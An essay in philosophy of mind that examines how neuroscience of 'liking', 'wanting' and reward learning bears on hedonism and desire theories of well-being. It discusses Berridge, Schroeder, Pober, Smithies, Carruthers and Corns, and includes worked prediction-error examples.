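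Winkielman and Berridge hold that an emotion can stay unconscious even when someone is paying attention and trying to describe it accurately. Work by Bornemann and colleagues, which Zhang and Winkielman cite, gives this view some support. Encouraging people to use their feelings as a guide did not make them better at detecting briefly flashed faces. If the faces had caused feelings that people were merely ignoring, one would expect the encouragement to help.

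*Affective realism*, from the online notes to psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, raises the related objection that people in such experiments are conscious of their feelings but unaware of where the feelings come from and what they influence. This would explain why the students did not connect the drink with the faces, but not why they rated their moods much the same after seeing happy and angry faces.

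Zhang and Winkielman suggest that the faces may instead have changed how good the drink seemed, without causing any separate mood. They point out that students in the 2005 experiments valued the drink more after happy faces. This is true of the price and of how much more they wanted to drink, but not of deliciousness. The deliciousness rating should have changed most clearly if the drink seemed better.

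A third possibility is that some of these reactions are reflexes and have nothing to do with emotion. Zhang and Winkielman reply that people's bodily responses to faces vary with their emotional state, which makes the responses more flexible than reflexes. They also cite an experiment in which Inman and colleagues electrically stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in responses to threat. Eight people showed changes such as a faster heartbeat, but only one reported fear. This suggests that the bodily part of an emotion can occur without the feeling. A sceptic could still ask why a fast heartbeat without fear should count as an emotion.

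Decerebrate rats cannot learn new dislikes, so if flexibility distinguishes "liking" from a reflex, it is doubtful that their reactions count as "liking". But the forebrain circuits that make the reaction more flexible may also produce a feeling. So the animals least likely to feel anything are also the least likely to show "liking" rather than a reflex.

When people eat sugar or fat, the gut sends reward signals to structures beneath the cortex. Carruthers counts these signals as unconscious pleasures, which fits his view that pleasure is a representation, since representations need not be conscious. Someone who rejects his theory could accept the same biology and say that the signals help the brain learn which foods to seek but are not pleasures. The example therefore illustrates his theory but is not independent evidence that unfelt pleasure exists.

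### The hedonist's dilemma

Suppose researchers do find a clear case of unfelt "liking". The man in the office kitchen eats his crisps, and his brain reacts to them as positively as ever, but he feels no pleasure. Is that reaction good for him?

Many people find hedonism attractive because they accept the experience requirement, the claim that nothing affects a person's well-being unless it affects the person's conscious experience. The requirement implies that a mother gains nothing from her son's ship reaching port until the news, or something else that follows from it, affects her experience. Unfelt "liking" makes it difficult for hedonists to keep everything they believe:

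1. According to hedonism, all pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it.
2. The man's unfelt "liking" makes no difference to his conscious experience.
3. If this "liking" is pleasure, then either it is good for him and the experience requirement is false, or not all pleasure is good.
4. If it is not pleasure, then "liking" can occur without pleasure, so taste reactions alone cannot show that anyone is better off.

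A hedonist who gives up the experience requirement can still say that well-being depends only on what happens in a person's own mind. Unfelt "liking" does belong to the man, whereas the ship is far from the mother. But it is hard to see why he should care about it. Suppose a patient is too deeply anaesthetised to feel anything, and all night a doctor drips sugar water onto her tongue and stimulates a hedonic hotspot in her brain. If unfelt "liking" is good in itself, the night was very good for her, and more hours of this would have been even better. Few people would believe this. A hedonist could reply that the example just appeals to the experience requirement again. That is partly true, but the patient would also have no obvious reason to be glad when she heard about it in the morning.

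Hedonists can more easily say that only felt pleasure is good. Many of them value pleasure for what it is like to have it, so this restriction is not arbitrary. But it changes the theory, because being a pleasure is no longer enough to make something good, and the hedonist has to explain why feeling it matters so much.

Someone who accepts the felt-quality theory can avoid even this change by denying that unfelt "liking" is pleasure. Both positions hold that the man benefits from his felt pleasures but not from his unfelt "liking", and they differ only over whether to call the unfelt "liking" pleasure. Both are more plausible than the claim that unfelt "liking" made the night good for the anaesthetised patient.

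Both positions limit what a hedonist can learn from taste reactions. An opioid drug that doubles a rat's positive reactions to sugar does not necessarily make the rat twice as well off, or better off at all, unless the rat feels the difference. The reactions are still evidence of pleasure. People usually report enjoying sweet tastes, and a healthy rat's reactions change with its body's needs, as people's enjoyment does. It is therefore reasonable to think that a healthy rat enjoys sugar. There is much less reason to think that a decerebrate rat does, even though it makes many of the same movements.

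Unnoticed feelings do not create this dilemma, because the experience requirement does not require people to notice what affects their experience. If Haybron is right, the humming fridge made the woman's afternoon worse even though she would have said she was fine. Similarly, a faint pleasure might have done the thirsty students a little good without their knowing it. When someone reports no pleasure, a hedonist therefore needs to know whether the person felt none or felt some without noticing, and a mood questionnaire cannot show which.

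## Does hedonism's idea of pleasure survive, split or fail?

Hedonists who count only felt pleasure as good already exclude some of what neuroscientists study as "liking", and they may have to narrow their idea of pleasure further. Researchers measure pleasure by a rat's licks, ratings of chocolate milk and patterns in brain scans, and many philosophers would also count being glad about a piece of news as pleasure. If these are not all the same kind of pleasure, hedonists have to decide which kind is good for people.

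### Natural kindism

Some philosophers use a general method for such cases called natural kindism, which Pober (2024) sets out in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. They start with what people already associate with a mental term, mainly the state's causes and effects. They then look to psychology and neuroscience to find what in the brain plays that role. If a single system plays it in much the same way in everyone, they identify the mental state with a state of that system. Whatever scientists discover about the system is then true of the mental state too. If there is no such system, they drop the term from scientific explanation.

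The method grew out of work on emotion. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths counts a category as a natural kind if researchers can study some of its members and reliably apply the results to the rest. Chemical elements and biological species are good examples. Domestic pets are not a natural kind for someone studying anatomy, though they might be for someone studying domestication.

Griffiths argues that "emotion" covers things too different to pass this test. A man waiting outside a nightclub feels a sharp poke in the back and spins round with a threatening face. His anger is brief and automatic, and it depends on old brain structures that people share with many other vertebrates. A woman's guilt about her failing marriage lasts through a long meeting with her husband and their lawyers and influences which demands she gives in to. Scientists may learn little about her guilt by studying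 his anger.

Griffiths compares "emotion" to "jade". The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, though people use it as if it named only one. Geologists need separate explanations of how each mineral originates and separate predictions of where to find it. A clear definition would not solve this problem. Vitamins are fairly easy to define as substances that people need but mostly cannot make for themselves, yet they vary so much that it makes little sense to investigate the nature of vitamins in general.

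To apply the method to pleasure, we first list what pleasure is supposed to do. People who enjoy something smile or lick their lips, say that it is good, feel better and try to get it again. The dopamine experiments cast doubt on whether pleasure causes the last of these, and it is still an open question whether the other three have a common source.

### Survival

The idea of pleasure could survive the discovery that pleasure depends on a network of brain sites instead of a single centre, just as the idea of water survived the discovery that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds* (Scarantino, 2009) describes the philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds. On this account, the members of a kind have a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism, but no single property has to be present in every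 member. Music and sugar could therefore both produce pleasure of the same kind even if they affect the network somewhat differently.

The best argument that hedonism's idea of pleasure survives is that different pleasures probably have a common evolutionary origin. Griffiths distinguishes similarities that come from shared ancestry from those that arise because different animals faced the same problem. Bat and bird wings do the same job but have very different internal structures. A chimpanzee's threat display looks unlike an angry human face, but the muscles involved and the order in which they move show a common origin. If people's enjoyment of music grew out of circuits that first evolved for food and sex, discoveries about the pleasure of eating should often apply to music too. The brain pattern that Kragel and colleagues built from other pleasures also picked out humour, which is the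 kind of successful prediction that Griffiths requires of a natural kind.

But other attempts to predict how one pleasure works from another have failed. Someone who knew only the rat experiments would probably not have expected an opioid blocker to leave people's liking of chocolate milk unchanged, or levodopa to increase their enjoyment of music.

"Pleasure" would survive as a useful everyday word if all pleasures play the same role, whatever mechanism produces them. A shared role would not make it a scientific category, just as it does not make bat wings and bird wings a single kind for an anatomist. For that, researchers need to show that what they learn about one pleasure usually holds for others. They have some evidence of this for sensory pleasures and humour, but very little for gladness about news.

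### A split

Suppose the man in the office kitchen is halfway through his crisps when he gets a message that a friend has recovered from a serious illness. He is so tired that he doesn't enjoy the crisps, although his brain reacts to them as positively as ever. He is pleased about his friend, but he feels no warmth or relief. If pleasure is felt enjoyment, he has none. If it is "liking", he gets some from the crisps, and if it is being pleased about something, he gets some from the news.

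The three meanings of "pleasure" give different answers about how good that minute was for him, which is a strong argument for splitting the idea. A hedonist who uses the word for all three has the same problem as a geologist who makes a single prediction about where to find jade, which is two different minerals.

Few hedonists would choose "liking", since it implies that the sugar water on the anaesthetised patient's tongue greatly benefited her. The main choice is between felt enjoyment and attitudinal pleasure. Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, explains how this choice affects what sort of theory hedonism is. If pleasure is a feeling that is good whatever the person's attitude to it, hedonism is an objectivist theory, meaning that something other than people's attitudes helps to determine what is good for them.

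If pleasure is an attitude, hedonism is still objectivist as long as the attitude itself benefits the person. If the benefit comes from the thing the attitude is directed at, such as the taste of a peach, the theory is subjectivist. But Fanciullo would not call that theory hedonism, because he defines hedonism as the view that well-being consists in pleasurable experience.

A hedonist could say that felt enjoyment, "liking" and being pleased are all good. The theory would then be pluralistic, with more than one basic property that makes things good for people. The hedonist would also have to say how much "liking" is as good as an hour of being pleased, and nothing in the theory suggests an answer.

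One reason to resist the split is that the three may be more closely related than jadeite and nephrite are. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Griffiths discusses, likens basic emotions to shots of liquor and complex emotions to cocktails made with them. Gladness about a friend's recovery might combine the reaction that sugar produces with a thought about the friend. Griffiths finds this approach to complex emotions promising, as long as we remember that basic emotions also occur on their own.

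Researchers could test the idea by giving people naloxone, the opioid blocker that reduced pleasure in erotic pictures, then showing them such pictures and telling them good news. If the drug reduced their pleasure in the pictures but not their gladness at the news, this would suggest that gladness does not depend on the same opioid mechanism. If it reduced both, the case for a split would be weaker. But hedonists would still have to decide what to say about gladness that nobody feels.

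### Failure

Jadeite and nephrite are both jade, and if pleasure split in the same way, hedonists would still have kinds of pleasure. The result would be worse for them if scientists replaced "pleasure" with categories that were not kinds of pleasure. Corns (2023), in *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds*, argues that scientists should replace "pain" in this way. In her view, each pain results from a complicated and highly individual combination of genetic, chemical, biological, psychological and social mechanisms, none of which is specific to pain. She concludes that scientists can therefore explain and predict more by referring to other things.

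For example, the philosopher Matthew Fulkerson defends "pain" as a scientific category by pointing out that music and pleasant smells can relieve it. Corns replies that music and pleasant smells reduce unpleasant feelings in general, so "negative affect" is the more useful category. The philosopher Sabrina Coninx hopes that patterns of brain activity will predict who will develop chronic pain, but accepts that the same patterns might also predict chronic itch. Corns takes this as a reason to use a broader category that includes both.

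Corns is a scientific eliminativist about pain. She would remove the term from scientific generalisations but keep it in everyday life, and she does not conclude that nobody is ever in pain. Someone who finds a stranger wailing and writhing on the ground can usefully think "she is in pain" without knowing which mechanisms are responsible.

Colin Klein objects that this halfway position is unstable. If everyday thinking is separate from science, he sees no reason to trust it about what exists, and if the two are continuous, a term that fails in one should be dropped from both. Corns replies that they are separate, and that we can trust everyday talk of pain because it helps us explain and predict what people do. This seems a good reply, since biologists and chemists also need different categories for their purposes.

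One could make a similar argument about pleasure. Enjoying a song may depend on memory, expectation, dopamine, opioids and affection for the singer, in a mixture that varies between listeners. Each of these is involved in more than pleasure. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that some apparent signals of pleasure may reflect only how strong a feeling is. Scientists might therefore explain more by studying intensity, expectation and learning separately than by studying pleasure.

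But Corns's argument doesn't transfer easily from pain to pleasure. She often replaces "pain" with "negative affect", and hedonists already hold that all unpleasant feeling is bad, whether or not it is pain. If negative affect is a useful scientific category, positive affect might be one too, and it is close to what many hedonists mean by pleasure.

Scarantino's work also leaves open the possibility that pleasure is a natural kind. Some psychologists treat "core affect", a combination of how pleasant and how aroused someone feels, as the basic unit of emotional life. Scarantino argues that core affect is not a natural kind, because it includes everything from ecstasy to sleep, and researchers who study it in fear may learn nothing about fatigue. He recommends looking for narrower categories and allows that "positive emotion" might be one of them. One can therefore reject pain, emotion and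 core affect as scientific categories without rejecting pleasure, though this is not evidence that pleasure is a natural kind.

### Does value need a natural kind?

A hedonist can reply that none of this matters, because an experience is good for how it feels, however the brain produces it. If two people enjoy a concert equally, it would be strange to say that only one of them benefits because their enjoyment depends on different circuits. Corns makes the related point that there may be a particular way it feels to eat an orange or to stretch after waking up, though science may never need a category for it. So even if pleasure is not a natural kind, pleasures may still have a feeling in common.

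This reply succeeds against anyone who argues that hedonism fails simply because a scientific category fails. But it leaves the hedonist relying mainly on introspection, which has not settled whether pleasures have a feeling in common. She also cannot cite shared brain circuits as support if she dismisses the brain as irrelevant whenever the evidence doesn't favor her view.

Hedonists also need to compare amounts of pleasure, such as the enjoyment of conversation and the enjoyment of food, to say which of two lives is better. This comparison is easier to understand if the two enjoyments contain different amounts of one feeling than if they are different good feelings with no common measure. Hedonists who care about animals also need pleasure to have a similar enough basis in rats and people, because otherwise they can't reliably infer a rat's pleasure from its reactions.

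Some philosophers have defended "emotion" similarly, by arguing that it is mainly an evaluative category, so scientific discoveries cannot undermine it. Griffiths agrees that emotion terms are partly evaluative, but he thinks nobody can cleanly separate their evaluative and descriptive uses. The same is true of "pleasure". Someone who calls an evening a pleasure is praising it but also describing how it felt, and she could be mistaken about that.

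### Mill's higher and lower pleasures

John Stuart Mill, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, tried to answer the charge that hedonism is a doctrine "worthy only of swine" by arguing that some kinds of pleasure, such as those of the intellect and imagination, are more valuable than bodily pleasures. He thought that people who know both would not give up a higher pleasure for any quantity of a lower one. While recovering from depression, Mill took great pleasure in the melodies of Weber's opera *Oberon*. He would almost certainly have ranked this above the pleasure of lemonade on a hot day.

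In *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, Roger Crisp and Morten Kringelbach use neuroscience to argue against Mill. If opera and lemonade were pleasant in different ways, one would expect the difference to show up in the brain, since experiences presumably cannot differ without some physical difference. But very different pleasures seem to involve similar circuits, so Crisp and Kringelbach conclude that there is probably no such difference. They add that evolution tends to reuse existing circuits, and that a common currency of pleasure would make it easier to choose between activities as different as listening to music and finding food.

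The argument is weakest where it infers similar pleasantness from similar circuits. The opera listener is following the music and the story, so her brain differs from the lemonade drinker's in many ways. Crisp and Kringelbach accept that thought might combine with activity in the pleasure circuits to transform the whole experience. They say the question must be left largely to introspection and philosophical argument until scientists know more about such combinations. In their own experience, lemonade and music are pleasant in almost exactly the same way.

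They also argue that evolution would not have produced a special connection between thought and pleasure unless it was needed. This is a reason to doubt that the connection exists, but not a strong one, since evolution also produces side effects that serve no purpose.

Even if the opera and the lemonade share the same pleasantness, that shows they have the same kind of value only if pleasantness is all that makes them valuable. Someone who values the opera for its beauty can therefore ignore the brain evidence, but a hedonist like Mill cannot, because on his theory beauty has no value of its own. He can still say that the opera is more pleasant. But if both provide amounts of the same thing, it is hard to see why enough lemonade would not match one evening at the opera.

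### Are pleasure and pain opposite ends of one scale?

Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick thought of pain as the negative of pleasure, so that equal amounts would cancel out. Shriver argues in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* (2014) that pleasure and pain are different types of experience and affect well-being differently.

Some of his evidence concerns how bad events affect people more than good ones. In a study by the psychologist Larsen, people recorded their feelings for 56 days, and raters judged how good or bad each day's events would be for an average person. On days when good and bad events were roughly balanced, people reported more negative feeling than positive. *The Contributions of Positive and Negative Affect to Emotional Well-Being* adds that negative emotions also tend to last longer.

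These findings are about how much good or bad feeling an event causes. They do not show that bad feeling matters more than an equal amount of good feeling, so a hedonist can accept them and count the extra bad feeling. Shriver considers a related reply by the philosopher James Griffin, who suggested that if a unit of pain seems to matter more than a unit of pleasure, we could adjust the units.

Shriver's main argument is that nobody can suffer without some desire for the suffering to end, whereas people can enjoy something without wanting it and want something without enjoying it. He supports the claim about pleasure with the dopamine experiments and the studies of drug users who worked for doses they did not report enjoying.

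For suffering, Shriver cites patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, who say they still feel pain but are no longer bothered by it. Stimulating this region made rats avoid a place where nothing had hurt them, and inhibiting it stopped rats from avoiding a place where they had been hurt. Shriver concludes that the unpleasantness of pain and the desire to avoid it depend on the same regions.

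For pleasure, Shriver mostly considers whether an animal or person pursues a reward, but for suffering he considers whether someone wants a present experience to stop. To compare the two fairly, he would need to consider whether people can enjoy an experience without favouring it at the time. Heathwood would say they cannot, so he would see the same connection with desire in both pleasure and suffering.

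The rat experiments also used avoidance as the sign of unpleasantness, so they could not have found unpleasantness without a desire to avoid it. Taste research has a separate measure, the gape, which is a facial reaction to unpleasant tastes. Shriver mentions the rats that ate eagerly during brain stimulation although their faces suggested dislike. This does not refute him, because the rats may have wanted the taste to stop but wanted to eat even more. But it shows how researchers could look for the separation he denies between unpleasantness and the desire to avoid it. Shriver accepts that later findings could overturn his view.

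Shriver then argues that suffering has a fixed disvalue, while the value of pleasure varies with how much the person wants it. In his example, one person gets a lot of pleasure from cake but has no strong desire for it, and another strongly desires cake but gets little pleasure from it. Shriver finds it hard to say whose eating has more value. A hedonist would say that the first person benefits more. The example is difficult only for someone who already thinks that desire contributes to value, and even if Shriver is right about the brain, no brain experiment supports that premise.

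Shriver also suggests that making others happier might never justify causing intense suffering. On this view, no number of people enjoying a new cosmetic could justify tests that make animals suffer. This conclusion does not follow from a difference in brain systems. Shriver accepts that people sensibly trade pleasure against pain in their own lives, as when they decide a good party will be worth the hangover. If such trades make sense within one life, an argument against making them between lives needs a moral premise, such as the idea that it is wrong to make one individual suffer for another's enjoyment.

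His more cautious claim is easier to accept. If pleasure and displeasure depend on partly separate systems, nobody can assume that what is true of the value of pleasure is true, in reverse, of the value of displeasure. A hedonist can still hold that an hour of good music makes up for an hour of toothache, but she needs a reason to think so.

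## What is a desire, if the brain's reward system is the guide?

Desire theorists need to define desire, just as hedonists need to define pleasure, and everyday language is little help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists wanting water, preferring mangoes to peaches, craving gin and having world conquest as one's goal. People call all of these desires, but philosophers disagree about whether they are the same kind of mental state. The man in the office kitchen "wants" the crisps, but whether he desires them depends on what a desire is.

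### The man who turns on radios

Many philosophers accept the action theory, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Pober quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". For example, a woman who crosses town in the rain to reach a particular bakery evidently wants something there.

Warren Quinn devised a counterexample to the action theory. A man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. He gets no pleasure from turning radios on and can give no reason for doing it. According to the action theory, he desires that the radios be on.

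Quinn himself thought the man's state might explain why he turns on radios but could not give him a reason to do it, even if doing it had no downside for him. Declan Smithies builds on this in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, arguing that every desire for something for its own sake gives a person some reason to act on it. Since the man has no reason to turn on radios, Smithies concludes that he has no such desire.

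A defender of the action theory could reject the first premise and say that the man has a pointless desire. Quinn's case does not refute this reply. But a defender who also holds the desire-satisfaction theory would have to say that the man's life goes a little better every time a radio comes on.

There may also be desire without any disposition to act. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. They cannot act and are not even disposed to, yet it seems they could want the sun to come out. Timothy Schroeder adds that intentions and habits also move people to act, so moving people to act is not enough to distinguish desires from intentions and habits. This matters for the experiments, because a rat might press a lever out of either desire or habit.

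### Desire as a state of the reward system

Schroeder proposed a different theory in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in a 2014 book, *In Praise of Desire*. Desires are connected with action, pleasure and reward, but Schroeder thinks only the connection with reward is essential. On his theory, to desire something for its own sake is to be set up so that representing it as obtained drives reward learning. A reward here is whatever triggers the kind of learning that leads a pupil to speak more in class.

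As Pober explains it, the reward system stores a value for each type of thing the animal has encountered. It uses these values to estimate how much reward the animal will get in the next moment. When that moment comes, it registers how much reward the animal is actually getting and compares the two. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + (learning rate × prediction error)

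The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience changes the expectation.

Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. He steps back as his partner approaches, she smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward for him, and he therefore desires it or, more likely, something it signifies, such as her approval.

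A desire is distinct from the learning signal it can produce, since people keep most of their desires while they are asleep, when nothing is setting off such signals. Schroeder compares the desire to a light bulb and the learning signal to its light. Thinking of the desired thing, or perceiving it, is like flipping the switch. The distinction also matters because people still want their morning coffee once they can rely on it, even though a fully expected reward produces no prediction error.

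As Quinn describes him, the radio man learns nothing from a radio coming on, so the reward theory correctly implies that he has no desire. But Pober mentions a harder version, in which the man's reward system does produce the right signals when he turns on radios and nothing else about him changes. The theory then seems to imply that he does have a desire.

A reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) also objects that Schroeder can use learning theory to reveal the nature of desire only by treating two meanings of "reward" as the same. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person has earned or worked for, whereas in learning theory it is something that changes later behaviour.

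The other objection concerns food. Because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder thinks we desire food only as a means to what the body permanently "desires", such as a steady level of blood sugar. The reviewer doubts that this is all a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake. If Schroeder were right, the man in the kitchen would have no intrinsic desire for crisps. Desire theorists usually count only intrinsic desires, so they would have to exclude the desire for nearly every meal.

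### The diner who expected to hate frog legs

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. In his example, Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host. She loves them, finishes the plate and orders them on later occasions.

He gives no figures, but invented ones can show how the theories differ. Suppose Marge's reward system assigns frog legs an expected value of −2, the first bite has a value of 6, and her learning rate is 0.5.

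prediction error = 6 − (−2) = 8

new expectation = −2 + (0.5 × 8) = 2

| | Expected value | Desires frog legs, on the reward theory? | Desires frog legs, on Pober's theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first bite | −2 | Yes | No |
| After the first bite | 2 | Yes | Yes |

On the reward theory, Marge desired frog legs all along, because her brain was already set up to treat that taste as a reward. Arpaly and Schroeder could make this less surprising by saying that she had always desired things that taste like chicken, but didn't know that frog legs do.

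On Pober's revised theory, to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding, so Marge forms her desire at the dinner. The expectation has to belong to the reward system, so merely believing that frog legs will be nice, or nasty, is not enough. A watering mouth is a better sign of that expectation, as in Pober's example of Homer, who buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child and finds it far too sweet. The revised theory implies that Homer wanted the bar, while the original theory implies he didn't.

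The revised theory fits the way people talk about Marge and Homer, but what it implies about them depends on how fast the reward system learns. With a learning rate of 0.2, Marge's expectation after the first bite would be −0.4. The theory would then imply that she does not desire more until she has eaten a second bite, even though she loved the first and is reaching for another.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to be able to move someone before she gets what she desires, but the brain can register a received reward only once it arrives. Expected reward, however, can rise as soon as a cue appears. In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to press one of two levers for apple juice when a light blinked. At first their dopamine neurons fired when the juice came. Once the monkeys knew the task, the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice.

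Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that desires as they define them move people indirectly, because past rewards shape present expectations. Someone orders coffee today because earlier coffees rewarded her. This is plausible for the coffee drinker but not for Marge, whose supposed lifelong desire had never moved her to seek out frog legs.

Their objection to the revised theory is that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers with the example of someone who both believes and hopes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the hope have the same content. If she wakes to grey skies, she should give up the belief, but if she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it to satisfy the hope. So a desire can have the same content as a prediction, as long as people use the two differently.

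That is a good answer about content, but the reward system lowers its expectations when a reward disappoints, which is how a belief should respond to evidence. In this respect, Homer's expectation is more like a belief about the chocolate than a hope.

The choice between these theories affects what a desire theorist can say about Marge's well-being. If her desire began only after the first bite, then that bite did not satisfy a desire for frog legs, even though she loved it. The theorist would have to explain why the bite was good for her by appealing to another desire, perhaps one for the taste she was experiencing at that moment.

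### If dopamine does not signal prediction errors

Schroeder identifies the reward system with a circuit of dopamine neurons in the midbrain and the regions they connect with. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* summarises the evidence that these neurons signal prediction errors. They fire more when a reward is unexpected, and they fire below their resting rate when an expected reward fails to arrive.

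Berridge and colleagues reject this reading because they link dopamine to "wanting", which they treat as separate from learning. Persistent urges are one reason to take their view seriously. Suppose the man in the kitchen first expected a bag of crisps to have a value of 6, but every bag has a value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, his expectation falls to 3.5 after one bag, 2.25 after two and almost exactly 1 after ten. If his urge were just this expectation, it should have faded long ago.

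The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* adds that dopamine neurons also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain. These responses complicate any account in which dopamine signals a single quantity.

Neither reward theory defines desire in terms of dopamine, so both could still be true if some other system does the learning. Pober relies on this when he describes the reward system by what it does and leaves open which parts of the brain do it. He knows of no challenge to the idea that the brain predicts rewards in some way.

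But both theories would lose much of their support if Berridge is right. They are attractive because one known system seems both to learn what is rewarding and to move the animal towards it. On his view, different processes do these two jobs, so a theorist who identifies desire with one has to explain why it isn't the other.

The salt experiment makes the problem worse for the revised theory. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the salt lever still had a negative learned value when the salt-deprived rats rushed to it. If expected reward means learned value, something else moved the rats, which undermines the argument from timing. Pober could include the state of the body in the expectation, but then prediction errors alone would no longer determine that expectation.

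The original reward theory fits the case of these rats better. Salt water is a reward for an animal short of salt, so the theory can imply that the rats desired it before they tasted it again. But if dopamine doesn't drive reward learning, Schroeder was wrong about where in the brain desires are.

### Desires with pleasure built in

Smithies and Carruthers both explain desire in terms of pleasure. Strawson considered an obvious way to do this, which is to say that people desire whatever they would be pleased to get. Smithies objects with the case of Charlotte, who wants to watch a game of bossaball only because she doesn't know whether she will ever have the chance. She would lose interest as soon as she believed that she would. So she wants to watch a game now, but she would not be pleased to learn that she was about to.

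He therefore holds that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it, and that the stronger the desire, the greater the pleasure. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena feels pleasure at the thought of Demetrius loving her and displeasure that he doesn't, which would explain why unrequited love is bittersweet.

Smithies thinks this also explains how people know what they want. You have to ask other people whether they want another glass of wine, or watch what they do, but you find out whether you want one yourself by imagining it and noticing how you feel. If a desire were a disposition to act, you would need to infer it from your feelings.

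The radio man is an easy case for the theory because he feels no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss had already argued that desires give people reasons only because they are dispositions to feel attraction or aversion. The later theory identifies that attraction with pleasure in what a person imagines.

It is less convincing about people who act without any such pleasure. Fred Feldman describes Bob, who must walk far in the hot sun to buy beer, and someone who does her duty for its own sake and honestly says she gets no pleasure from it. Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased to make progress towards his beer. If he isn't, he walks because he has to, without wanting to. The dutiful person may act because she believes it is right. People do talk this way, but someone who has devoted her life to a cause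 would be surprised to hear that she never wanted it to succeed.

Berridge's rats do not refute this theory. A rat with extra dopamine may eat food that seems to disgust it, but Smithies doubts that the rat feels pleasure at the prospect. If it doesn't, then like the radio man it has a motive but no desire. This reply is consistent, but nobody has measured what a rat feels when it imagines food, or shown that these rats imagine it at all. Smithies accepts that some simple animals may have likes and dislikes but no desires, because they cannot imagine alternatives.

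Carruthers's theory is similar, but it relies on his view that pleasure represents things as good. When someone imagines an outcome, her pleasure or displeasure becomes part of how she represents it. Carruthers describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome "with pleasure built into it".

It follows that a desire can be mistaken, as pleasure can, and that it does not by itself aim to change the world. The intention a person forms after weighing her desires has that aim. But Carruthers allows that desires also include an automatic urge to act, which will lead to action unless the person holds it back.

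### Is "wanting" a goal?

If pleasure is part of every desire, "wanting" something one neither likes nor expects to like must be some other state. In *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers suggests that it is a goal or intention. For example, on days of intensive writing he often takes a break to play solitaire. He decides that one game will be the last, then finds himself playing another, though by then he is bored, expects no enjoyment even from winning, and doesn't mind the thought of going back to work. (He never published the manuscript. A reviewer had pointed out that it overlapped heavily with a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Berridge.)

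He argues that habit can't explain all such cases. Stopping a habit rarely upsets people, but addicts can become very distressed when they can't get a drug. They will also take the drug in an unfamiliar way if no other way is available. An emotional impulse, such as the urge to run from a bear, doesn't explain the elaborate plans some addicts make.

A goal can explain both the planning and the distress. If someone in a hot room decides to open a window and finds it stuck, she feels frustrated because her intention is blocked, though the intention itself is not a feeling. She may take off her jacket and go back to work, but she may try the window again when she next sees it.

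Goals usually come from imagining options and responding to them. *Liking versus Wanting* proposes a second way, in which a cue for something that used to be rewarding creates the goal of getting it, whether or not the person now expects to enjoy it. The main evidence comes from rats that had learned to pull a chain for food. After researchers gave them a drug that would make the food disgusting, the rats kept pulling the chain until they tasted the food again. If they had been imagining the food and responding to it, they should have stopped at once.

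The manuscript also cites experiments on people. In one, volunteers judged either the meaning of a word or its number of syllables, depending on which shape appeared on a screen. A hidden shape that signalled the other task made them slower and less accurate. This suggests that a cue can activate a goal unconsciously. But the experimenters had already asked the volunteers to do both tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence that cues can create new goals.

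Other findings about "wanting" fit the proposal less well. Rats that nibble and bite a metal lever do nothing to get food by it, whereas a rat with the goal of eating should go to the tray. The salt-deprived rats changed their response to the lever before they had tasted salt while deprived, unlike the rats that kept pulling the chain. Rolls describes "wanting" in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* as a conditioned tendency to approach rewards, which can influence actions aimed at a goal. Most plausibly, a burst of "wanting" often leads people to adopt a goal, which then explains their planning and frustration.

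*Liking versus Wanting* says in a footnote that the everyday idea of desire covers at least two kinds of state. People say that they want a drink when they feel a longing for one, but they also say that they want to go hiking on Saturday when they have merely decided to. If the footnote is right, "desire" is like "jade", which refers to two different minerals, and a desire theorist has to say which kind of desire benefits people when it is satisfied.

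### Do people ultimately pursue only pleasure?

These theories also bear on psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately seek only to gain pleasure and avoid displeasure. Berridge has argued against it on the grounds that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately. If someone can "want" a drug without expecting to enjoy it, she does not seem to be pursuing pleasure.

In *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, Schroeder (2014) agrees that psychological hedonism is false but thinks Berridge's arguments do not succeed on their own. He holds that the neuroscience can refute psychological hedonism only with the help of some philosophical principles.

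The case against psychological hedonism has a gap. Psychological hedonism is about the ends people seek, and a burst of "wanting" might move someone without giving her an end, just as the radio man's state moves him. A psychological hedonist could accept all the experiments and say that "wanting" makes people do things roughly as habits do. Ruling this out requires a principle about what it is to seek something for its own sake, which the reward theory would provide. If people seek whatever their reward systems treat as a reward, Juan can seek his partner's approval for its own sake.

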